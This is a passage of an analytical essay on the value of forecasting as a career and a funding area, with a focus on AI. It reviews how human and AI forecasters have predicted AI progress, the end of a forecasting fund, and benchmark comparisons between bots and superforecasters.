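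Another defender compared forecasts to seat belts, which were useful long before campaigners got people to wear them. Abramovitch replied that investors should stay away from a startup that says it only needs better marketing, and that people took up AI chatbots almost at once. He said important people already know about the large prediction markets and don't use them to make decisions. The seat belt comparison makes forecasting look better proven than it is. Crash data could show that belts saved lives, but nobody in the debate cited a controlled trial showing that forecasts improve decisions. Eva Vivalt, an economist involved in a platform that collects forecasts of research results, said she was planning one. She already uses forecasts for the modest purpose of working out how large her experiments need to be.

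#### A game that feels like work

Abramovitch's last complaint is that forecasting is fun in a way that suits effective altruists unusually well. Someone can correct a market from 57% to 53% and feel they have improved the world's thinking. Lifland has admitted being somewhat addicted to Metaculus and then Manifold, and one Swift Centre forecaster tries to forecast only when paid.

A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity adviser that has made many forecasting grants, gave the most thoughtful reply, speaking for himself. He agreed that forecasting had more status than the evidence justified, and he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. But he had recently investigated a large grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank, and nearly everyone he interviewed treated the probabilities as almost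 a by-product. They valued having to write useful questions, discuss their disagreements openly and break their reasoning into parts.

If the people he interviewed meant that most of the value lies in this process, they are probably right. In the invented example, the funder would benefit most from learning that its choice depends on whether "early" is more likely than 40%. Once it knows that, a rough estimate is often enough. However, the interviews offer only impressions, and they suggest hiring people who can run such discussions, who may not be those with the best Brier scores.

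### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate focus area in February 2024, while saying it was still uncertain which kinds of project were most promising. On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. Applications had closed less than three weeks earlier for the call for AI forecasting tools, which was supposed to distribute $8 million to $10 million, and Coefficient Giving said it would probably support fewer projects than planned. It lists the fund as inactive from 30 March but still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

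The notice gives no reason for the closure, so it isn't necessarily a verdict on the field. The funder doesn't seem to think forecasting is worthless, since even Abramovitch, who welcomed the news, expected it to keep giving at least about $5 million a year. But it would probably have kept a separate budget for forecasting if it considered the field one of its best opportunities.

The change matters more for people planning a career. Forecasting projects must now compete with AI safety research and policy for the same money, and one commenter expected the grants to become more useful as a result. Some projects were already competing for it. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes the $1.07 million grant for the expert panel as part of its AI work. Forecasting jobs also depend on the decisions of very few people, as nearly two-thirds of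 the fund's giving in 2025 went to one institute in one grant.

### What would the same person add elsewhere?

In 2024, Lifland broadly agreed with the view that effective altruists significantly overrate forecasting as a cause while the rest of the world significantly underrates it. Both can be true, because another forecaster adds little to a research group full of Metaculus users but could add a lot to a ministry that has never put a number on a risk. Lifland also thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, leaving aside AI research groups such as Epoch.

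A technical safety researcher tries to change AI systems directly, for example by finding a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. If the method works and companies adopt it, it helps even if nobody changes their mind about strategy. This gives research an advantage over forecasting, which helps only if it changes what somebody else does. But the record of technical safety research is less tangible than one might expect. One commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes includes AI legislation but no advance in technical safety. If a lack of visible results were enough reason to stop funding forecasting, it would count against much of safety research too.

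People in AI policy also depend on others' decisions, but they are closer to those decisions because they draft the rules, brief officials or become officials themselves. If the founder of Cultivate Labs is right that institutions ignore accurate forecasts, the scarce skill is getting an institution to act, and a policy job teaches that better than a forecasting job does. People in policy jobs can still use forecasting skill to decide which rule to push for, or to notice when an argument about AI timelines doesn't affect the decision they face.

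Rosenberg would rather compare his institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish data, such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data. All of them inform many people a little, and he has been disappointed by most attempts to measure their impact. The comparison is fair for a funder choosing among research organisations, but if think tanks' impact is just as unproven, matching them would show little. One critic pointed out that Rosenberg's defence contained little besides its arguments about AI, so the institute should have to compete with everything else in AI safety. Rosenberg largely accepted this, but argued that measuring AI belongs alongside governance and technical research because it helps people in both fields choose what to do. For an individual, the comparison is with the best other job they could get, which for a good programmer or an experienced civil servant is often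 not at a think tank.

Even if past grants had a poor return, one more worker could still add a lot. One of Abramovitch's critics imagined that $100 million of grants had produced only $10 million of value, but that another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The programme as a whole would still have produced less than it cost, but the new grant would have produced twice its cost. Past grants could also have a good return while new staff add little, if one early success accounts for most of the benefit.

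An analyst's impact depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose ten analysts help a government make a decision worth 100 units of good. The tenth added nothing if the other nine could have done it alone, but the team would have achieved nothing without the tenth if only that analyst understood what the minister needed to know. An analyst also adds little by taking a job that would otherwise have gone to someone equally able. The public evidence about grants can't establish how often each of these happens, but it does give a reason to prefer forecasting jobs where a named decision-maker is waiting for the answer.

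Some forecasting takes so little time that it needs much less justification. In a comment on the LessWrong version of Abramovitch's post, Lifland described annual surveys in which hundreds of people predict AI benchmark scores, company revenue and similar measures a year ahead. The surveys are meant to show whether AI is moving faster than people expected and whose predictions to take seriously. He doesn't expect them to inform important decisions directly. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 survey and guessed that his helpers spent another 20 to 60 in total, and he considered even that a borderline use of time.

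## Are human forecasters accurate and scarce enough to be worth employing on AI?

Skilled forecasters, including Lifland, have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 he admitted that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects). He had not foreseen how many easy improvements researchers would find once OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to language models. He had also given too little weight to how quickly AI systems had beaten earlier benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, on which they overtook humans in about a year and a half. He moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

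### Forecasts of what AI can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where people with opposing views tried to change each other's minds. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists had given a 21.4% chance to the score that AI reached on MATH and 25% to its score on MMLU, while superforecasters had given 9.3% and 7.2%. Specialists had given the Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over these three questions and one about a reading test, specialists gave what happened a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%.

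All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

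The institute now also surveys a standing panel about AI every month. One early round drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of the IARPA tournament. They therefore earned the title with geopolitical forecasts made more than a decade ago.

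In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Length here means the time a task takes a skilled human, and the best system was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the increase predicted by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

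People who follow AI closely did better over one year. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began a survey, which Lifland helped run, asking readers to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025. It drew 421 people, most of them early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

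| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
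| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, but they look slightly better than they were because many people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the software score to 71.7% and the mathematics score to 24%. The largest benchmark error was on cybersecurity. Some forecasters had failed to extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny.

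People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Their average scores were -0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about -6 to 2, and the difference could easily be luck. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, because they doubt the scores mean much. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence of whose AI timelines to trust.

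Lifland, who considered the survey barely worth his time, found this comparison informative but thought people were reading too much into the rankings. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third, but he pays attention to her forecasts almost entirely for reasons other than her ranking. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of his colleagues who shared their results: Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. The 2026 survey adds a question about uplift, and its final answers will come after the end of the year.

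In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and readers would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

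### Forecasts of revenue, harm and politics

Forecasters' record is more mixed on AI's effects in the world. Those in the survey predicted roughly half the revenue that the three companies went on to earn and about three times as much public concern as there was. They were also overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of their 80% confidence intervals contained the answer, compared with 87% for the software benchmark.

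The survey's questions about harm were whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI explains that many forecasters doubted that models could invent truly new threats and overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with basic training. These questions tested whether forecasters could predict a company's judgement of danger, and don't directly measure how much harm AI has caused.

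Politics has been even harder to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed the 2021 blog post that got Kokotajlo noticed and found that its technical predictions held up, while most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Nardo argues that politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI will go, and that methods that work for technical progress, such as extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph, often fail in those areas.

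Generalists have their best chance to contribute on the political side of AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, and someone who can judge whether a parliament will pass a bill may add more to an AI policy team than another person who can extrapolate benchmark scores. But none of these studies tested superforecasters on a large set of political questions about AI, so this advantage is plausible but unproven.

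### Why success in geopolitics may not carry over

Good geopolitical forecasters learn to start from the status quo, which tends to score well because most coups and wars that people worry about do not happen before the question closes. Metaculus's standard instructions tell its own AI forecasters that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. AI benchmark scores usually improve rapidly, so the same habit leads people to guess too low.

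Top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. As one example, he cites top human and AI forecasters who in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A long run of errors in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck than a single low forecast.

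Accuracy on short-run questions is even weaker evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. In the Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. An employer therefore can't use short-run scores to tell whether someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% is more likely to be right than someone who puts it at 20%. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

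Lifland suspects that a question's complexity and the specialist knowledge it needs matter more than its time horizon. Choosing a chess move is a kind of forecast, and chess experts do it better than superforecasters. A grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organisation is also predicting what the money will achieve, and Lifland expects most people would trust the grantmaker's prediction over a superforecaster's. He was unsure where long-range AI questions lie between geopolitics and chess. His own results suggest they are some way from geopolitics. While he ranked first on INFER, he came 15th in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and 70th out of 146 in an AI contest on Hypermind. Both contests were small, and in the Hypermind contest the crowd did as badly as he did on the two questions he missed.

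### How scarce is the skill?

Lifland argued in 2024 that many people who work on AI could forecast well if they tried. Becoming a superforecaster mostly means beating the small group of people who make 100 forecasts on Good Judgment Open. He guessed, very roughly, that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff would become superforecasters if they put in the time.

He also doubts that a lot of practice helps much. Researchers have found that about an hour of training makes people more accurate, but he knew of no study showing that they keep improving over hundreds of hours. If he is right, an AI safety organisation could get most of the benefit by training its existing researchers for an afternoon, and would gain little by hiring someone who had spent two years competing in forecasting tournaments.

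Nobody has tested his guess, and he has an unusual view of what is easy. The guess is also about reaching the superforecaster threshold, which he considers fairly low, so it does not imply that half of all safety researchers could match Samotsvety. Still, it fits the tournament results, in which specialists without a forecasting reputation did as well as superforecasters overall and better on AI.

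The stronger argument for employing generalists is that they can improve a group. The median forecast of all the tournament participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Superforecasters may also be quicker to change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, those on the institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts did, and their median date for AGI ended up at 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. But they had started from a lower estimate of AI's impact, so some of this was catching up.

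When the two sides are very far apart, averaging their numbers is not much use. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Lifland has favoured similar work on AI risks, preferably by people with both specialist knowledge and an excellent forecasting record. Such people are much scarcer than those with only one of the two.

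### AI systems against the best humans

Human forecasters now also have to compete with software. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated automatically from data such as share prices and questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. It uses a one-outcome Brier score, where lower is better. This is half the two-outcome version, so always saying 50% earns 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. Those scores are equivalent to missing by about 28 and 32 percentage points on every question.

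The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, and that Cassi's ranked slightly ahead of them on the market questions. In February the median superforecaster on the institute's panel had expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028. The institute's researchers came closer by extending a trend line, which pointed to parity in late 2026.

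The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. To compensate, the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 on hard questions can rank above one who scores 0.09 on easy ones. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single period. The objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges it and planned a new round with humans for autumn 2026. The market questions have a separate flaw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it was shown, so a system could do well on these questions largely by copying that price.

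Metaculus runs a cleaner test, in which ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions about future events. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the bots gave 70% and the professionals gave 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about -13.

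The bots averaged -11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, -20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and -1.25 in spring 2026. In the newest results, published on 1 December 2026, they averaged -0.26. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would usually differ by at least this much through luck alone. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

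Humans may stay ahead on less standard questions. In spring, Metaculus found that professionals did better on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and bots did better on numerical ones, although the samples were small. A more important gap is in conditional forecasts of what would happen under a given policy, the kind Coefficient Giving preferred. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

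### What this leaves for people to do

AI can now do most of the work of putting probabilities on precise, short-term questions. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes Preseen's system reading Amharic election results for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. People who answer clients' questions for Good Judgment, or estimate each week how likely a crisis is to get worse, are therefore the most exposed to automation.

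Research posts like those at the Forecasting Research Institute are less exposed to automation, because they involve choosing which questions to ask. Software can already draft questions, and Cassi's system breaks each problem into smaller ones before it forecasts. But someone still has to find out which decision a ministry is about to make and what would change it, and that information is often private.

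Building models of AI progress looks more durable, since neither human nor AI forecasters have been good at predicting it. Someone has to decide which measurements matter, whether a trend will continue, and how much one can infer about real research from a benchmark score. A strong tournament record is weak evidence that a person can do this, or that they can judge arguments about misalignment or takeover. No leaderboard shows whether humans or AI systems are better at judging those arguments.

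Persuading decision-makers is the hardest task to assess. De Neufville argues that a probability alone rarely helps them, because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. He hopes AI will make forecasting useful to everyone by answering such questions in detail. If so, some officials will no longer need a human forecaster's advice. Cheaper forecasts alone won't get a reluctant minister to act, but someone the minister already trusts might. That trust usually comes from knowing the policy area and the people in it.
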